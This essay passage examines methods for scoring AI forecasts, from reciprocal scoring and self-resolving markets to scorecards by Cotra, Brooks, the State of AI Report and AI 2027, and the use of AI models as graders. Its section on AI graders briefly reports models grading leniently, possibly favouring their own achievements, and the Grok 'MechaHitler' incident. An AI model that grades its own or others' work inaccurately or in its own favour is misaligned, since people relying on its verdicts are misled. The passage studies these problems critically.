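Karger and colleagues answer several objections of this kind. Forecasters might adjust their answers because they expect the other group to be biased, but they have less reason to if everyone has a strong record. Forecasters might also withhold something they alone know, but large teams find most things. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, the chance that they all miss it rises to 60%, and the most valuable information about AI may be known to only a few people in one company. To discourage laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest making everyone contribute visibly to discussions,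 rewarding good explanations, hiding who is on which team, and using more than two teams.

These measures make cheating harder, but they can't do much about a mistake that everyone shares. One test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022 to forecast disasters such as nuclear war and human extinction. For years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts, and the institute scored them on how well they predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those who predicted this best also tended to be less worried.

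| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 (median) | Everyone in the group | Top fifth at reciprocal scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the world, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have scored higher because they know what their friends think. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

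According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with forecasters' views of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately thought this 30% likely would have scored better by predicting about 2%, to match the superforecasters, even though 30% was the more accurate forecast.

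A reciprocal question on "human-level AI by 2045" could produce scores within a month. But each group would first have to guess which definition the other was using, and the easiest way to match the other's forecast is to give a number both have already seen, such as Metaculus's median. The groups could then agree perfectly without having thought about AI. The method rewards agreement, which leads to truth only if the other group is seeking the truth and is good at finding it. The best case for the method is as an addition to ordinary scores. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes using it this way, to test skill on questions that are hard to score objectively, such as which explanations are insightful.

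### Markets that settle themselves

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) try to make agreement depend more on information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else gets paid for moving the forecast towards the final one.

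Someone who moves the forecast from q′ to q is paid r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)), where r is the final forecast. Moving it from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.09 if it ends at 50%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. This removes most of the appeal of everyone lazily giving the same answer, because almost nobody would get paid.

The gap between a forecaster and the last person is there to prevent manipulation. In one example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event has a 49% chance but could pretend to have seen evidence for 99%. The next person knows almost nothing and believes it. If that person's forecast settles the payment, the liar earns much more than an honest forecaster, because the rule pays more for agreement on a confident number. When many people with their own information forecast in between, the lie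 has little effect on the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough people in between, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

The proof for self-resolving prediction markets assumes that all traders start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly and have some information that is independent of the others' given the true outcome. Proofs for ordinary prediction markets need most of the same assumptions, which is a reasonable defence. But ordinary markets eventually pay out on the actual outcome, so traders who all believed the same overconfident report about AI will lose money. A self-resolving market pays out on the last trader's forecast, so if that trader believed the report too, they will all be paid despite the error.

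*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that an ordinary market settled at its own final price is a bubble, with no underlying value to hold the price in place. It discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which was right about 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy isn't evidence for or against self-resolution, because the traders had thought it would pay out on real results. Srinivasan and colleagues' design differs in that it pays for each change in the forecast and stops at random, but they too say that the most important next step is to test it on real people.

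The market would also provide no way to find out what its traders meant by "human-level AI by 2045". Srinivasan and colleagues mention a strange equilibrium in which everybody swaps the labels for yes and no. A shift in meaning could go unnoticed in the same way. If most traders thought the question was about passing a Turing test, someone forecasting the automation of all work would lose money even if their forecast was correct.

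### Forecasts of later forecasts

People can also predict what forecasters will say later. To forecast the price of gold in 2100, for example, traders in one market could bet on a second market's forecast in 2030. Traders in the second market could bet on a third market's forecast in 2040, and so on to the end of the century.

If the later forecasters are honest and well informed, a forecaster's best prediction of their forecast is his or her own current probability. For example, the forecaster with the software-project test was equally likely to move from 65% to 90% or to 40% by 2030. If other people will react the same way, 65% is also the best prediction of their 2030 forecast. It will be 25 points off either way, for a penalty of 0.0625, but no other number has a lower expected penalty.

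A chain, which scores each forecast against a later one, handles shared mistakes better than reciprocal scoring because the later forecasters know more. Someone in 2022 who thought AI had a serious chance at the mathematics Olympiad would have done badly at matching other people's forecasts that year, but could have done well at predicting the forecasts they would make in early 2025. Unless a real verdict on 2045 eventually settles the last link, however, the chain rewards forecasters for correctly guessing how opinion will change rather than for being right about the outcome.

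Biases can also build up along the chain. If the forecasters of 2030, 2035 and 2040 each add five percentage points out of enthusiasm, and each group correctly allows for the enthusiasm of later groups, the 2030 forecast will be 15 points too high. Someone who believes 65% today should then say 80% to score best. A change in what people mean by "human-level AI" would carry back to earlier forecasts in the same way, so every forecast in the chain needs the same written definition.

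If forecasters give a probability for each possible arrival date, graders can score part of the forecast early without relying on later opinion. This works with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is −ln of the probability given to what happened. Suppose one person gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2035 and another gives 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the first has already incurred a penalty of 0.51 and the second 0.11, and later events can only add to these. Graders can assign these penalties without agreeing on a definition of human-level AI, as long as AI still falls short of every reasonable one. Once it meets some definitions but not others, they will disagree about the outcome again.

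## AI predictions graded year by year

A forecaster who plans to grade a prediction within a year can leave some terms loose and will probably still remember what they meant. Several people who write about AI now keep scorecards of such predictions. Most of them grade their own work, so the scorecards also show how people treat unclear cases that affect their own record.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

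Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026 she published ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of task, she named an easier version that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her verdicts on all ten. Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, had done much of the marking.

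| Task | Easier version (80%) | August verdict | Harder version (20%) | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Not met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
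| Game design | A cheap visual novel with two hours of play | Probably met | A game as good as certain favourites of hers | Not met |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | A paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Met "in spirit" |

The models disagreed about whether an AI had organised a children's birthday party. Fable thought one probably had and nobody had written about it, while Sol thought it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol but called the case unclear, because an AI might manage the party only if someone spent more on setup than a children's party is worth. In her January post, she had partly foreseen this problem. She allowed the AI roughly the budget that a person would charge for the same job, and said she would ask well-informed friends about anything too expensive to test. Her rules were therefore good enough,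 but she had no real party on which to test the prediction.

The prediction about AI planning a wedding was easier to grade, although wedding planning is the harder task, because Cotra was sure she would have heard about the first wedding planned entirely by AI. She thought she might well have been a guest.

Fable at first graded the four-minute video prediction as met, since several companies advertise products that seem to do exactly that. The verdict changed after Cotra asked the models for the best actual videos and they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

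The prediction about a mathematics paper was the hardest to grade. Cotra first counted it as met because AI had produced new theorems, but readers objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. "Write a paper" covered both making a discovery and writing it up, and the discovery turned out to be easier for AI. Cotra decided that AI had met the prediction "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

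If a good enough four-minute video appears by the end of the year and the other clear verdicts stand, Cotra's average Brier score will depend on the two doubtful cases.

| | Paper counts as met | Paper counts as not met |
|---|---|---|
| Party counts as met | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Party counts as not met | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A forecaster whose 80% and 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated should expect an average score of 0.16. Eight of her ten predictions succeed in the bottom left corner, so her confidence looks exactly right. All ten succeed in the top right corner, which makes her look too cautious. Her ruling on the paper worsens her score by 0.06 whatever happens to the party, so she can't have made it to improve her record.

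### The State of AI Report

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) gives the record since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses out of 69. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The predictions come without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

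The State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as nearing a threshold without crossing it. The full list of verdicts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes partials that don't fit this definition. A 2018 prediction that deep learning would go on dominating discussion got a partial because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". A 2025 prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections got one because the elections hadn't happened yet. It would have been better to leave that prediction open than to grade it as partly right before it was due.

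Only 8 of the first 59 grades were partial, but 5 of the latest 10 are. Those 10 score 20% if a partial grade gets no credit and 45% if it gets half credit.

The report graded some of its predictions generously. In 2023 it predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It counted this as a hit because one song "already did this" and another had reached number 27 in Germany. If a song had already done it, the prediction fails the test that Luu applied to Kurzweil's eyeglass displays, and reaching number 27 in Germany doesn't satisfy the prediction. The report also predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best one with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model it counted as a hit scored 89.5%, compared with 90.9% for the best model, and had about a fifth of the parameters,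 which is a partial by the report's own definition.

A third prediction scored as a hit was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. According to the scorecard, the 2024 edition "broadened" the wording to "acquires or builds", although the report's stated rule is never to edit the original wording. The evidence was that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly raising huge sums and that large cloud companies were designing their own chips.

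Counting the song and the chip company as misses and the image model as a partial would lower the record slightly, to 43%, or 54% with half credit for partials. Anyone can check this because the report gives a reason beside every grade. The report is also stricter than Kurzweil about lateness. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded that prediction a miss in 2019 and kept the grade after 2022, when chips were at the centre of American export controls.

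The rules also say that every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. But "AGI 2027" leaves AGI undefined and has no threshold, so whoever grades it will have to define AGI at the same time.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded companies that make robots for homes and warehouses, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that each event would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first review. As of the eighth, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he had not changed the original predictions, dates or comments, and had only added new comments beside them.

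Meanwhile, other people have started using the words differently. In 2018, a driverless taxi was supposed to need no human help. Waymo, the leading American service, has nobody in the driving seat, but its cars can request guidance from remote staff. Most passengers would call these cars driverless, though Brooks doesn't. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff responded late, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

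He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but aren't what everyone had been promising, and he claims those predictions as accurate. The label helps readers see that the meaning is in dispute, but he settles every such dispute in his own favour.

In the post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he handled one of these predictions better. He had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now agreed to count services like Waymo's, but noted that Waymo had been in five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. Fifty by the end of 2027 was out of reach, so he was right on either meaning of "driverless". A vague prediction can be scored without settling its meaning if it holds even on the reading least favorable to the forecaster.

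In the same post, Brooks ruled on seven predictions before their dates had passed. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and all six succeeded. The seventh, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, failed. The six successes are weak evidence of how well he judges timing because, as with Mark Post's "at least three years" for cultured meat, a longer wait can't make them wrong. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036 because of how he phrased them.

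These predictions were still worth making. In 2018, some readers took offence when he said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right to doubt the enthusiasts, though he suspects that even 2027 was far too early.

His most debatable success concerns AI. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that people would already have published papers about it. He identified this as large language models such as ChatGPT, while admitting that he hadn't known it would be them. They fit the dates and the prediction about papers. But a large language model is a deep neural network, so a literal reader would say the next big thing beyond deep learning hasn't arrived.

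### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Ten months later, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first part of the story with what had happened. For the numerical predictions, the group estimated the pace of actual events as a share of the pace in the story. The story had leading companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, which by simple proportion is a third of the predicted pace.

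The group's overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because it considers computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI can do.

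The group's graph of AI's predicted time horizon contained an error, so the forecast could be graded in two ways. The time horizon is the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. It was growing at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the published line, and at 104% when compared with a typical path from the group's model, which is closer to what the group had meant to publish. The group reported both figures. Both are reasonable, because the first measures progress against the forecast readers saw and the second measures it against what the forecasters believed.

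Another item in the story predicted how much AI would speed up software research at AI companies. After the story came out, METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, and the forecasters lowered their estimate of the starting point, the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was then about what they had originally believed for the start of the year, so there seemed to have been no progress toward the predicted speed-up. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that this grade was arguably too harsh, since the speed-up had certainly grown during the year.

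The group commented on the story's descriptive passages but didn't score them. It accepted a passage about AI agents working like employees because the "spirit" was right, although the story described people giving them orders through Slack or Teams and few people were doing so. It dismissed another correct prediction as easy because it was already true when the story was published. It left open the prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A footnote limited this prediction to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged, and xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own.

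In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The biggest error concerned public attention to AI. A survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the group than it had a year earlier, and the group wondered whether it had chosen the wrong measure. It may have, but forecasters who replace only the measures that went against them will make their record look better than it is.

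### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Some of his comparisons only require looking up a number, while others depend on his judgment.

| Item | Forecast | Outcome | What marking it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Reading a score |
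| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Reading a score |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Adding company figures |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Trusting a rough estimate |
| Solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | Deciding what counts as AI solving it |
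| Todd's informal expectations for 2026 | Recent trends continue | About three on track, three or four too slow | Todd's judgment |
| Company leaders' public claims | Various | Slightly too optimistic | Todd's judgment |

Grading whether AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics, takes judgment, because people usually guide the AI to some extent and a grader has to decide how much guidance is too much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the LEAP panel's version of the question as whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one. That wording makes a yes more likely, but the grader still has to decide what "substantially" means. Here the decision hardly matters, because no sensible reading would move the answer from 2026 to anywhere near 2054.

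Even with precise numbers, a grader has to choose which ones to compare. Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Cotra, reviewing her December 2024 predictions for 2025, found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Respondents to one survey predicted that AI would score 88% on a well-known programming benchmark by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%. But Cotra's revenue forecast was far too low, and so was the superforecasters'. The evidence therefore supports Todd's conclusion well for mathematics and revenue, but less well for benchmarks in general.

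### AI models as graders

AI models can now do much of the grading. Taylor-Watt had graded his own predictions the year before, and for *AI predictions 2025 report card* he asked three AI assistants to grade his predictions as well. One prediction was that Google would "consolidate" its lead in AI video and lead in AI-generated worlds. ChatGPT gave it eight out of ten, even though it wrote that rivals had narrowed the gap. It seems to have graded whether Google had a good year. A strict grader would have given a much lower mark, because Google had not consolidated its lead if the gap had narrowed.

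In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately AI can resolve forecasting questions. Their AI agents read news articles and company forecasts and wrote 14,073 questions due between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Other agents checked whether each question was worth forecasting, unambiguous and possible for an AI to resolve. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three criteria and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

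In January 2026 three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided the answer. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and the AI system had got four of them wrong. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

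The expert found 97 questions sound and thought the other three should be annulled because the data they relied on were unavailable. The AI system made four mistakes. It got two of the 97 sound questions wrong and gave a yes or no to two of the three that had no proper answer. The error rate on defective questions is very uncertain because there were only three of them. But if both error rates held in a set where half the questions were defective, the system would get about a third of the set wrong.

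Gemini was biased against annulling questions. It would not have annulled any of the 1,499, and all five annulments came from Opus. Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. When one question depended on what a government web page had shown during a certain period, Gemini checked the current page, found a date in the right range and answered. Opus either found archived copies or determined that it couldn't check.

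Agents also had trouble confirming that something had not happened. An American attack on Greenland would be reported, so the absence of reports shows there wasn't one. But a search can find no news of five additions to a sanctions list even if they were made, and Gemini got that question wrong. Cotra's wedding and birthday party differ in the same way.

The checks for ambiguity would have removed a vague forecast such as "human-level AI by 2045" before it reached the resolving agents. Such a forecast also has no answer key like the published sanctions list, so an AI grader's error rate on it would be no easier to measure than a panel's.

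Agreement between AI graders is weak evidence too. Two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed about 100 times with the third, whose instructions were worded differently. Several copies of one model could agree on what "human-level" means because they have the same training and prompt. Giving an AI grader several written definitions and reporting its verdict under each would be more informative, and this is easy to automate, though it would be tedious for a person.

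AI graders may also have something like a conflict of interest. One of the achievements Cotra asked about was Fable's own, since it had finished a Pokémon game in June. She reports two cases where a model's first verdict was more generous than hers, the birthday party and the four-minute video, and both verdicts were Fable's. Two cases are far too few to show a bias, but anyone using AI graders could check for one by having models from different companies grade the same list.

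### Marking one's own predictions

Forecasters who grade themselves usually do well. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct "by my count". He may be right, but a forecaster who writes the predictions, chooses which ones were high-confidence and counts the correct ones can be lenient at each step. The State of AI Report lists the backlash against data centres among its notable calls, although it adds that the published grade for that prediction was only a partial.

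Self-graders may want to support a broader argument as well as earn a good score. Cotra marked the mathematics paper against herself, and the AI Futures Project chose the lowest of its possible averages. Both are good signs, but Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project all think that AI could soon become very powerful and that people are unprepared for it. Forecasters with this view who admit "I expected too little" lose some points but support their broader argument. Someone known for doubting AI has the opposite temptation, so it helps to know a grader's general views as well as whose predictions they are marking.

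An outsider can grade the forecasts, though expert panels cost far more than a blog post. A cheaper safeguard is for graders to state in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for each verdict in its review of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. If the stated evidence appears and the verdict stays the same, readers will know that the grader has changed the standard.

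Marking a forecast early helps mainly because the forecaster still knows what the words meant, but that memory can fade within 13 months, even for an honest forecaster answering a precise question. In December 2024 Cotra predicted that the combined revenue of three AI companies would reach about $17 billion a year later. The survey question was about December's revenue multiplied by twelve, which came to $30.5 billion. When she reviewed her prediction in January 2026, she first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which was very close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion by a growth rate that seemed right. A friend told her that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there gives about $24 billion.

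The wording of a prediction can also change between the forecast and the review. In January, Cotra's harder game prediction required a win rate comparable to a top player's. Her August review quotes it as that of a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is an easier standard. AI was far short of both, so the change made no difference this time. A forecaster can guard against changed wording by keeping a dated copy, and against unclear meaning by writing a sentence or two beside each prediction about what it is meant to capture. Cotra's note on budgets did this for the birthday party prediction. A similar note specifying that the paper prediction was about the mathematics, not the prose, would have settled how to grade it.

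Grading predictions frequently can also mislead. A prediction that AI will do a task can be marked correct as soon as AI does it, but can't be marked wrong until the deadline. A review in August will therefore count the predictions that came true early and leave the rest open, which makes progress look faster than it may turn out to be over the full year. Numerical trends are less prone to this problem. For example, Cotra forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Within weeks, Planned Obsolescence called her software forecasts much too conservative, because the measured trend was already well ahead of the path she had expected.

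Annual marking could help with a distant forecast too. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2045 could record every January whether the best current system qualifies and, if not, what it lacks. By 2045 the forecaster would have made 19 dated rulings. Anyone reading them in order could see whether the forecaster kept adding requirements as machines met the old ones.
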